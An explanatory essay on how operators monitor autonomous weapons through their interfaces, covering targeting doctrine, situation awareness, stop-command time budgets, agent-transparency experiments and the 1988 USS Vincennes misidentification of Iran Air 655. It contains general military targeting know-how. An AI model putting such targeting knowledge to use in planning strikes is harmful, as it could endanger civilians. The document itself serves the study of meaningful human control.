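# How operators monitor an autonomous weapon through its interface, from planning to assessment of the strike

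## Autonomous weapons, the targeting cycle and what an operator needs to know

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Such weapons predate the current debate about artificial intelligence. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, entered service with the United States Navy in 1980. During an engagement, it searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no input from the crew. Weapons like it have mostly been used against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects machine learning to extend this kind of targeting to more types of targets and locations. By then, the person who activated the weapon may be far away, with only a screen, an alarm or a log to rely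 on.

Governments and lawyers still argue over the definition of an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, holds that no one can agree on what the term means. The wordings are similar, though. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the chair of the intergovernmental talks in Geneva all describe weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention; the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 adds "identify". According to Sari, the difficulty is the word "select". People write a target profile, which describes the category of thing to attack, and the weapon compares its sensor data with that profile. "Selection" can mean this whole process, including the part people do, or only the weapon's part. The distinction matters in practice because much of what an operator needs to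 know is whether the object in front of the sensor really belongs to the category that the people who wrote the profile had in mind.

Software that only advises people falls outside the definition. Project Maven, a US program that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, does not apply force itself, and a person makes at least one decision between its output and an attack.

The operator is the person who activates, supervises or can stop the weapon during use. The interface is the hardware and software through which the operator receives information from the weapon and gives it commands. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists buttons, dashboards and touchscreens as parts of the interface.

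A probe is any part of the interface, such as a readout, alarm, query, self-check or record, that shows the weapon's state or actions or lets the operator ask about them. "Probe" is a working term here. Puscas writes of cues, alerts, prompts and dashboards. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "probe" for a question an experimenter asks to test what the operator knows. Such a question is called an "awareness question" here.

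### Approving, supervising or only activating

How much an operator can do with a probe depends on what is left to decide once the weapon is on.

When a person must approve each attack, no attack takes place if the operator does not respond. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The operator has to know enough about a particular object to approve an attack on it.

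When an operator has a veto, the weapon picks a target and attacks it unless the operator objects in time. That time can be very short; crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had 10 seconds in 2003. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, often with no prompt to look for it.

Some weapons act alone once activated, either because their designers provided no way to stop them or because of link loss, when operator and weapon can no longer exchange data. Puscas notes that hours, days or weeks may pass between activation and the use of force, and that the operator may not know where the weapon will strike. The operator of such a weapon must therefore have all the information he or she needs before activating it.

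The boundaries between levels of human control are less clear in practice. An operator who approves every suggestion has very little control, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely. An operator can also have a veto in principle but be unable to use it. Matthew Johnson, an expert whom Puscas interviewed, called a system that its crew cannot override "fully autonomous by neglect".

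Lawyers disagree about how much target verification an operator can finish in advance. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari understands the ICRC to want the operator to complete that duty before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that this is impossible when the operator has chosen only a category of target, because the duty applies to the actual person or object under attack, and nobody knows which one that will be until the weapon finds it. On the ICRC's view, the operator would verify the target mainly through the displays used in planning. But if Sari is right, some verification always remains after activation, and a person can take part in it only if the interface still reports what the weapon has found. Sari's argument seems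 to describe better how these weapons work, but it does not settle how much of the remaining verification a machine may do.

### The deliberate cycle and the fast sequence

Armed forces do not treat an attack as one act of choice. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners and described targeting as a process in which people exercise control at many points, most of them well before anyone fires. The latest public edition of US doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides that process into six phases:

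1. **Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent.** The commander sets priorities, lays down how forces must identify targets and decides who may validate them.
2. **Target development and prioritization.** Analysts study possible targets and what an attack on each would achieve. Staff check them and rank the survivors on a list.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners compare the available weapons and other means against each target.
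4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** The commander's staff match targets to actual forces, sensors and weapons.
5. **Mission planning and force execution.** Units plan in detail and carry out the attack.
6. **Combat assessment.** Staff judge what the attack did, and the results feed the next round.

This is deliberate targeting, which is used for targets that planners know about early enough to plan for. Although the phases are numbered, Ekelhof found that they overlap and run in both directions. NATO follows much the same scheme and adds a check near the end. Before firing, the crew must confirm that the object they are about to attack is the one that others validated. An autonomous weapon takes over work at this late stage. Sari points out that its onboard sensors and computers are far weaker than a headquarters' resources, so for the foreseeable future he expects it to match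 objects against a profile that people have already prepared.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the plan missed, usually within the current 24-hour period of operations. A target may have been on file but out of sight, or nobody may have foreseen it. Dynamic targeting differs from deliberate targeting in its timing. A superseded edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, because planners can often schedule an attack on a mobile target.

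The fast sequence has six steps. The first is to *find*, or detect, something that might be a target. The next two are to *fix* it, by establishing where and what it is, and to *track* it as it moves. A track is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, movement and assigned identity. The fourth step, *target*, is to choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain a decision. Forces then *engage* the target and *assess* the result. NATO adds a step, "exploit", before the assessment. The whole sequence runs inside the larger cycle, mostly in phase five, with less time for the same checks.

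The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Neither version of the cycle appears to have changed, but the evidence is indirect because the text has not been released. Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and their account, which NDTV published in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting and new material on civilian harm but mentions no changes to the phases or steps. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), dated August, keeps the 2018 names for the phases and includes a lesson on find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The content of the steps may still have changed. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announces a new edition of the service's targeting publication, with 50 revised definitions from joint doctrine and changes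 to dynamic targeting that it does not specify.

The larger change is that operators would move from approving actions towards vetoing them. According to NDTV, the revised text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them. The text is describing future systems, and a Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

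### What the operator must know at each step

The table combines planning with the six fast steps. The pairing of steps with probes is a reconstruction, not doctrine, and a weapon need not have all of the probes.

| Step | What the operator must know | Probe that could show it | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | What fits the target profile, where and for how long the weapon will search, which civilians are likely to be there | Map of the search area with time limits; preview of the proposed plan | Whether to activate the weapon, and within what limits |
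| Find | What the sensors have detected and what they cannot see | Sensor picture with gaps marked; sensor self-check | Whether to look closer or distrust the picture |
| Fix | Where the object is, which identity the software has assigned and on what evidence | Identity readout with a confidence score; query for the evidence | Whether to accept the identification |
| Track | Whether the record still follows the same object, and what that object is doing | Track history; alarm for a lost or doubtful track | Whether to keep, correct or drop the track |
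| Target | Which object the weapon will attack, what surrounds it and how much time remains | Target marker with countdown; alert when conditions change | Whether to approve, veto or let the attack proceed |
| Engage | Whether the weapon has fired, where it is heading and whether a stop command can still work | Status readout; link indicator | Whether to stop the attack |
| Assess | What the weapon hit, whom it harmed and whether it behaved as planned | Images of the result; time-stamped record of events | Whether to attack again, report harm or withdraw the weapon |

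An error at one step in this table carries through to the later steps. If the software identifies a bus as a military truck at the "fix" step, the track, the target marker and the countdown will all work correctly but apply to a bus. Every probe relies on the weapon's own sensors and software, or on another source with its own faults, so a display can work as designed and still mislead. A confidence score helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

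### From seeing to understanding to stopping

An operator has to turn the information on a screen into knowledge. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and Puscas adopts the standard account of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels. Level 1 is perception of what is present, Level 2 is comprehension of what it means for the task, and Level 3 is projection of what will happen next.

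In a hypothetical case, an operator supervises a weapon that is searching a stretch of road, and the display shows a new track moving north at 50 kilometres an hour. Reading this correctly is level 1. Understanding that the track comes from a village on a market day, and that the weapon has matched it to the profile of a supply truck, is level 2. Foreseeing that the weapon will attack in about a minute, when the vehicle will be next to a queue at a checkpoint, is level 3. A display of positions and speeds supports level 1 well but leaves the operator to work out levels 2 and 3 alone. Good awareness also includes noticing that events have moved outside what the automation can handle.

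Three more terms describe what the interface must support. Puscas takes them from work by Johnson and colleagues on designing human-machine teams.

- *Observability* means that the operator can see the system's status.
- *Predictability* means that the operator understands how the system behaves, and so can anticipate it.
- *Directability* means that the operator can influence it.

Observability, predictability and directability only partly correspond to the levels of awareness. Observability supports perception, and projection requires predictability. Directability has no counterpart among the levels, and it can fail by itself. An operator may understand that a weapon is about to hit the wrong vehicle but have no command that will stop it. The weapon will also hit the wrong vehicle if the stop button works but the display gives the operator no reason to press it.

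Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows, during use, what the machine is doing, why, and what its software predicts will happen. Explanations given after the event can improve an operator's understanding of the machine for future use, but they come too late to help with the current one.

Giving operators more information is not a simple remedy, and the UNIDIR study is most useful in explaining why. Puscas interviewed eight experts and relied heavily on research into automated systems, including cars, because far less exists on autonomous ones. Her conclusions about weapons are therefore partly inferences from other machines. That is reasonable for conclusions about human attention, which does not depend much on what the machine is for. People cannot watch a quiet screen for hours and stay alert. Automation makes this worse because, according to Endsley, the more automated and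 reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. Operators of a weapon that rarely fails also get almost no practice at handling failures.

Designers have proposed various remedies. The British Ministry of Defence's concepts centre suggested giving operators things to search for, such as defined objects or anomalies, since searching keeps the mind engaged. Ming Hou, another of the interviewees, mentioned messages that prompt the operator to check the system's status. Endsley doubted that such small tasks go far enough and wanted operators to have meaningful work. Mennatallah El-Assady, a specialist in how people interact with machine learning, proposed that the system display a prompt such as "I need input" or "I do not know" when it needs the operator's help. That would relieve the operator of constant watching,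 but it works only for failures that the software can detect, so the operator would get no prompt when the system makes a mistake with high confidence.

Simplifying the display is not a safe solution either. Several experts in the study object that it hides the system's complexity from the user without reducing it. What to leave out depends on the decision the operator has to make. Operators of reconnaissance drones, for example, wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about pointing it at the right place, so designers could remove direct control of roll, pitch and yaw from the interface without harming the mission. Removing it would be a mistake if the operator's job were to notice that the aircraft was flying wrongly.

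### The time budget

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). For a given weapon, the time budget, another working term, is the time left before an effect becomes irreversible minus the time needed to notice, understand, decide and act.

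An operator first needs to know the point after which nobody can undo a decision to use force. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, calls this the execution moment, and gives as examples a sniper pulling the trigger and the launch of a weapon that no one can recall. The operator can cancel a missile strike until impact if the missile accepts a stop command, but only until launch if it doesn't, however long the flight.

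As an example with invented numbers, suppose a vehicle drives into the target area while such a missile is in flight. The weapon sends an alert 40 seconds before impact. The alert takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 25 seconds to notice it, understand it, decide and press stop. The command then takes 2 seconds to take effect.

40 − 2 − 25 − 2 = 11 seconds to spare

Now let the alert come 25 seconds before impact, with everything else the same.

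25 − 2 − 25 − 2 = −4 seconds

The stop command arrives 4 seconds too late, even though a record of the event would show a prompt alert, a correct decision and a working link. With these delays, an alert that comes less than 29 seconds before impact is too late to stop the weapon, though the operator may still think there is time to intervene.

A link with no delay would recover 4 seconds, which would bring the late case to exactly zero. A display that let the operator understand the alert in 15 seconds instead of 25 would recover 10. An earlier alert would help most directly, but it would be based on less evidence, so more alerts would be false, and crews who see many false alerts learn to discount alerts.

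The operator's 25 seconds are the least certain number in the calculation. An anonymous expert in the UNIDIR study described command centres where nothing happens for a long time and then something suddenly does, and said that it is hard to make sense of the situation at that moment however good the interface. An operator who needs 25 seconds in a test, when expecting an alert, may well need more in the fourth hour of a quiet watch, and taking 36 seconds would eliminate the margin in the first example.

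## Planning: displays that explain the machine's proposed plan

Operators have the most time to think during planning, but the further ahead they decide, the less accurately they can picture the situation the weapon will meet. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) describe this trade-off in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They recommend making moral decisions as early as possible while keeping the means to adjust the plan at the last minute.

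Armies have a routine for checking a plan before anyone acts on it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe how a subordinate first restates the mission and the commander's intent, then explains in detail the plan for carrying it out, including routes, risks, resources and timings. The commander can ask questions and correct misunderstandings. When software proposes the plan, the operator needs a display that allows the same kind of check.

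### Three levels of explanation

The best-known model for such displays also comes from the Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents it for "agents", meaning software that can work out its own plans towards a goal. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what the operator knows, to describe what the interface shows. Level 1 covers the software's goal, current state and proposed action. Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it considered, and level 3 covers the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

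Suppose an operator has three armed unmanned aircraft and must search 12 kilometres of road between 06:00 and 08:00 for trucks that fit a target profile. The planning software proposes sending aircraft 2.

| Level | What the screen would show for this patrol |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal, state and proposed action | Map with the search area outlined and the route of aircraft 2; the task and its time limits; fuel and faults for all three aircraft |
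| 2. Reasons and constraints | Aircraft 1 is nearer but has no thermal camera, and the forecast is fog; the route bends around a hospital |
| 3. Predicted outcome and uncertainty | Search complete between 07:30 and 08:10; effect of fog on identification unknown; plan assumes little civilian traffic, from a survey nine days old |

Much of this can be shown graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype in which a proposed route is a dashed line that turns solid when the operator confirms it. They also cite Kilgore and Voshell's suggestion to make a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can arrive and fainter the less suited it is to the task. Aircraft 1, the nearest, would then be large but faint, and the operator could see at a glance why the software had not chosen it.

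Suppose a message this morning told the operator that the village market had moved to today. The plan looks sound at level 1, and every reason at level 2 is true. Only the assumption about civilian traffic, shown at level 3, conflicts with what the operator knows. If the screen didn't show that assumption, the operator would have to remember the market unprompted and guess that the software had no record of it.

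In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below. The levels of transparency are more independent, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. That would work in the patrol example, since the important line is at level 3. But nobody had tested the suggestion, as Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department's research organisation.

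Uncertainty is the hardest part to display, because people are bad at reading probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, although it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues found the research on remedies inconsistent. They recommended ranges over single numbers, graphics over numerals, and training users in what the predictions mean. They also advised presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people who think in terms of losses tend to take bigger risks. That framing is a poor fit for weapons, because a 95% chance of destroying a truck doesn't show how likely the attack is to kill bystanders. The display needs a separate estimate of civilian harm, with its own uncertainty.

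### Measuring whether the explanation helped

A good explanation should help the operator tell sound plans from flawed ones, not simply agree more often. Chen and colleagues expected a transparent display to lower trust in unreliable software, and they judged success by what the operator does with each proposal. They count accepting a sound plan as a correct acceptance, and rejecting a flawed plan in favour of a better one as a correct rejection. The errors are rejecting a sound plan and accepting a flawed one. In a fifth outcome, the operator rightly rejects a flawed plan but replaces it with another flawed one.

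Researchers have to report the correct acceptance rate and the correct rejection rate separately. An operator who approves every plan has a correct acceptance rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero, but will still have high overall accuracy if most plans are sound.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, measured both. Their participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For every mission the software proposed plan A, its recommendation, and plan B, its second choice. Participants had to weigh the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each plan. Before each mission they also received four messages, two of them relevant.

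Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. One display showed only the plan. Another added the software's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked uncertainty by making wedges and vehicle icons translucent and adding lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, made the software's recommendation wrong and plan B the right choice.

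Bhaskara reports the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the plan alone. Subtracting the gains from the rates gives the first row of this table.

| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons improved the rates of both correct acceptance and correct rejection. Also showing uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14 points, but the two-point difference in correct acceptance was not statistically significant. One would expect this if reasons mainly help people see why a plan is good, and stated uncertainty helps them see where to look for flaws.

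With only the plan on the screen, participants chose correctly in about 68% of missions, slightly more than the 62.5% (five missions out of eight) they would have got right by accepting plan A every time. With the fullest display, they chose correctly in about 86% of missions but still accepted nearly one flawed plan in five.

Response times and workload did not differ between the displays. This was the most encouraging result for designers of weapon interfaces, because earlier research had found that transparency slowed people down and increased their workload. The explanations could still have these effects in a real operation, since Bhaskara lists time pressure and extra workload among the conditions that researchers still had to test.

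Participants also trusted the software's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone. Mercado and colleagues count this as a benefit, but that seems doubtful because the software was wrong equally often with all three displays. The more important result is that participants rejected more bad plans despite their higher trust. Everything on the displays was also accurate, which an operator in the field could not assume.

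*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a summary of the Army laboratory's work, describes the fullest display as covering all of level 3, both predictions and uncertainty. Because that display combined the two, it was unclear which had helped, so Kimberly Stowers and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2016 that separated them. One display gave the plan and reasons, another added predictions, and the last added uncertainty as well. The statements of uncertainty gave the information the software lacked and the assumption it had used instead. For example, in a search for a missing man, the display showed that the length of the search was uncertain and that the software had assumed he would be found quickly.

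Barnes and colleagues report that showing uncertainty again improved performance, most clearly in correct rejections, with a similar trend in correct acceptances. This time trust did not rise significantly. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, also found that showing uncertainty did not increase trust further, and concluded that more transparency does not necessarily increase workload.

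The follow-up is weaker evidence than the first experiment. Bhaskara notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report full statistics for the acceptance rates, so it is unclear which differences were significant. Participants also rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable of the three, but it is unclear whether that difference was significant either. If the rating holds up, operators may do best with a display they find less usable, and a designer who relied on their preferences would remove the information that helps them most.

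### When more information made things worse

Bhaskara reviewed five sets of experiments, including those by Mercado and Stowers, and found that showing operators the machine's reasons for its plan usually helped, but adding further information sometimes undid the gain, so more transparency was not consistently better.

The clearest case is a convoy experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues, in which participants guided manned and unmanned vehicles through a simulated town while software recommended changes of route. They also had to answer messages and watch for threats. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third group saw both the reason and the age of the report behind it. Participants who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. Adding the age of the report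 cancelled this improvement, yet the participants who saw it trusted the software most.

An earlier experiment by Wright's group did find slower decisions. Participants chose routes for a squad of soldiers accompanied by a robot, and those who saw reasons spent longer at each checkpoint than those who saw only colour-coded routes. Seeing reasons reduced fuel use, but participants who also saw predictions used more fuel than those who saw reasons alone.

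Results on situation awareness are also mixed. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2015) found that transparency helped people match their trust to a machine's reliability without overloading them, but did not improve their situation awareness. In a 2016 experiment with a robot that accompanies a squad, Selkowitz and others paused the simulation to ask participants questions that tested their awareness. Showing predicted outcomes improved comprehension and projection. Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, as scores with and without it did not differ significantly. The result therefore does not support Bhaskara's reading of it as a sign that too much information overwhelms people.

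The studies disagree partly because their participants had different tasks. Mercado and Stowers asked people to choose between two plans, and uncertainty about either plan bears directly on that choice. Selkowitz's participants watched a robot and had no plan to reject. Wright's convoy participants had a decision to make, but they were also scanning for threats and answering messages, so they had less attention left to work out what a detail meant.

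The form of the information also matters. An operator who reads "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" knows what to worry about, but one who sees only that a fog report is an hour old still has to decide whether fog lasts that long. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and others in which the display marked each source of information green, yellow or red for reliability, based on factors such as age and weather. When the task was demanding, people with these markings lost less performance than people without them. Reliability markings and report ages were tested in different experiments, so the evidence only suggests that telling operators how far to rely on an old report is better than just printing its date.

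Chen led the work on the model and co-authored most of these experiments, so they do not independently confirm it. The tasks simulated route planning, searches and base defence. The penalty for a wrong choice was lost fuel or points, and nobody had to judge whether an attack was lawful.

### Showing the operator the rules

A well-explained plan can still break the rules of engagement. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Ronald Arkin, Alan Wagner and Brittany Duncan, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a "responsibility advisor" that shows the operator, before the mission, which legal and operational constraints apply to the weapon. It also records who authorized the mission and who overrode a constraint. In the patrol example, the operator would see the ban on attacking the hospital as a rule in force, as well as the bend in the route, and the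 advisor would record the name of anyone who lifted the ban.

The main objection is that software cannot reliably encode legal judgement. Van Diggelen and colleagues do not discuss the advisor, but they give an example of this difficulty. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. The law requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, but the researchers conclude that these principles offer little guidance in such a case. They add that small changes in context can greatly change the moral assessment. A list of constraints written before the mission cannot anticipate them all.

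Arkin replies, across his work on ethical controls for weapons, that the software does not need a lawyer's judgement. People derive the constraints from existing law and rules of engagement for a narrow kind of mission, and the weapon fires only if those constraints permit an attack. He also compares the machine with real soldiers, who sometimes break the law, rather than with an ideal decision-maker.

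This is a reasonable defence of a weapon that refuses to fire when in doubt, but it still depends on the weapon recognizing when it should refuse. The advisor's task is easier because it leaves the decision to a person, but operators may mistake its list for legal clearance. The screen can show that a rule against attacking civilians is active, but not that the target profile will exclude market traders' trucks. An operator prone to automation bias might see that every constraint is active and stop checking for problems.

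A record of who approved the plan makes it harder for a commander to deny having authorized it, but does not prove that the commander understood it. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a badly designed system can make a scapegoat of someone who had too little time or information to intervene. Madison and colleagues cite a principle from the debate on autonomous weapons that someone who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising acceptable control. A fairer record would therefore also include what was on the screen when the operator approved the plan and how long it was displayed.

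### Making a bad plan easy to reject

Most plans from a competent planning system will be sound, and the operator adds little by approving them. The operator is there to catch the flawed ones, so a plan display has to make a bad plan easy to recognize and reject, even if that makes good plans look less impressive.

Coloured warnings can help the operator recognize a bad plan. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a design from the German Aerospace Center for fighter pilots who manage several drones. The display has bars for each plan's expected success rate, compliance with the mission's objectives, and risk. Icons under the bars are grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one, and the pilot can click on them for detail. In the paper's example, an air-defence missile system appears near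 an airfield that the drones are about to attack. The current plan's expected success rate falls, icons turn red, and two alternative plans appear beside it in the same format.

This should work well for a threat that the software has data on. Earlier simulator studies of the same display style found that users identified abnormal system states accurately. But if the planning software has no record of the market in the patrol example, its icons will stay grey. Mercado's participants had to reject plans with this kind of flaw, where the problem lay outside the software, and a list of the software's uncertainties helped them. The grey icons don't give the operator such a list. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the design with fighter pilots, and the most informative trial would include plans with flaws that only the pilot could know about.

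Rejecting a plan also has to be practical. In Mercado's experiment this was easy, because the correct alternative was already on the screen. An operator who rejects the road patrol may have no alternative and may have to amend the plan alone, at the risk of adding a new mistake. If approval takes one click and rejection takes ten minutes of replanning, a tired operator has a reason to approve. The display could make rejection quicker by letting the operator correct an assumption, such as the level of civilian traffic, and have the software plan again. It should also offer "do not activate" as an ordinary choice next to the plans.

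Even the 81% rate of correct rejection is probably optimistic for a weapon in service, because the software in the experiment was wrong in three missions out of eight, often enough to keep operators suspicious. If a crew instead reviews 200 plans and two are flawed, an operator who approves all of them is right 99% of the time but misses both flawed plans. To find out whether the display works, testers therefore have to plant flawed plans among the sound ones and count how many of the flawed ones operators reject.

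## Detection and tracking: the Aegis displays on the USS Vincennes, 1988

Operators can misread even an accurate track. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter descending towards them. They shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it.

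Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. But nobody on the ship could identify the aircraft by eye, so the crew had only their instruments and what they told one another to go on.

The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains the report by the investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, and reviews by his superiors, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe, who disagreed with each other on an important point.

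The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers, displays and weapons. In the combat information centre, four large screens showed the senior officers a map with a symbol for each track, its course and speed, and a text label of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show current altitude, so to read it an operator had to select ("hook") a track at a console, where a small readout listed its altitude, range, speed and identification codes.

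### Seven minutes

Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and fighters, at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. One of its guns then jammed, and the ship turned sharply to aim the other, throwing books and equipment off the consoles.

The table follows the investigation's timeline. Distances are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

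| Time | What the system recorded | What the screens showed | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away, just after take-off | Track 4474, "unknown, assumed enemy" | One operator hears "possible F-4"; others believe they hear "F-14" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet, 303 knots | The same aircraft, now track 4131 | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots | A military code on a separate indicator; then an "F-14" label on the large screen | "Possible F-14" on the internal voice circuit |
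| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, 350 knots | The airway as a single line | An officer calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft; Rogers raises his hand to acknowledge it |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Number 4474 now attached to a different aircraft | Rogers holds fire; some operators later remember a falling altitude |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Rising altitude on readouts for track 4131 | Rogers hears correct altitudes until about 15 miles, then "decreasing" |
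| 10:24 | Launch at 10 miles and 12,950 feet; impact at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | Altitude still rising | Rogers orders the missiles fired at 10:24:05 |

Rogers had told his superior that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He waited longer because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft that would confirm it was a fighter.

Meanwhile, operators on the Vincennes were radioing warnings to the aircraft that quoted altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and finally 10,000 feet, which showed that it was climbing. The crew had the correct altitudes for most of the encounter but still came to believe that the aircraft was descending.

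### An identification signal from somewhere else

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 mainly because of a system called identification friend or foe. A ship sends out a radio signal, and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. Airliners and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 for the whole flight.

At about 10:20 the ship's identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had read it on an indicator that accepted replies only from within a chosen area, called a range gate. According to the investigators' reconstruction, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved across his screen, but the gate stayed near the airfield because an operator had to move it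 by hand. A military aircraft on the ground could then have answered, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. Crist thought this plausible, though nobody verified where the signal came from.

If the reconstruction is right, the indicator displayed a real reply but gave the supervisor no sign that it came from the wrong place. The tracking computer, which tied each code to a particular track, never held a Mode II code for the airliner. The crew therefore had two displays that disagreed, and nothing alerted them to this. Bode and Watts's survey of air defence systems, *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), counts an understanding of a system's known weaknesses among the conditions for real human control. Here the supervisor needed to know that the symbol and the gate could be in different places.

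Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, interrogated the aircraft again and received only Mode III. This did little to weaken the belief that it was an F-14, partly because an enemy might also use a civilian code. Iranian fighters that threatened American ships in April had sent no code. By then someone had also labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen, without showing the source of the identification or how certain it was.

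Crowe doubted that the misidentification changed the outcome. He argued that without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have treated it the same way. But Crist found that the air-defence team was convinced from that moment on, and this affected how they heard everything that followed.

### A track number used twice

Rogers later offered an explanation other than stress for the reports of a descent. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, recorded and tested it. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) explains that American and allied ships shared tracks over a data link, and each ship drew its track numbers from its own block. The Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474, while a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched both tracks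 to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the operators.

Another American ship then gave the number 4474 to an A-6, a naval attack aircraft that was descending and gaining speed far to the south-east. Rogers said that when the airliner was about 20 miles away he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the old number and got data for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

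The tapes support part of Rogers's account. An operator did call up the wrong aircraft at about the time he described. At 10:22 the operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when the system was showing it as an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Fogarty concluded that the data link had not mixed up any tracks, but he had checked whether two aircraft shared the number 4131, whereas Rogers's account concerns 4474.

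Dotterway plotted the recorded altitudes against range and found a correlation of only −0.293. When she removed the single reading from the A-6, the correlation became −0.997, with the points almost on a straight line. She took this as support for Rogers. The change confirms that the odd reading came from a second aircraft, which the recorded bearing had already established, but it doesn't show who heard the reading or whether anyone reported it as a descent.

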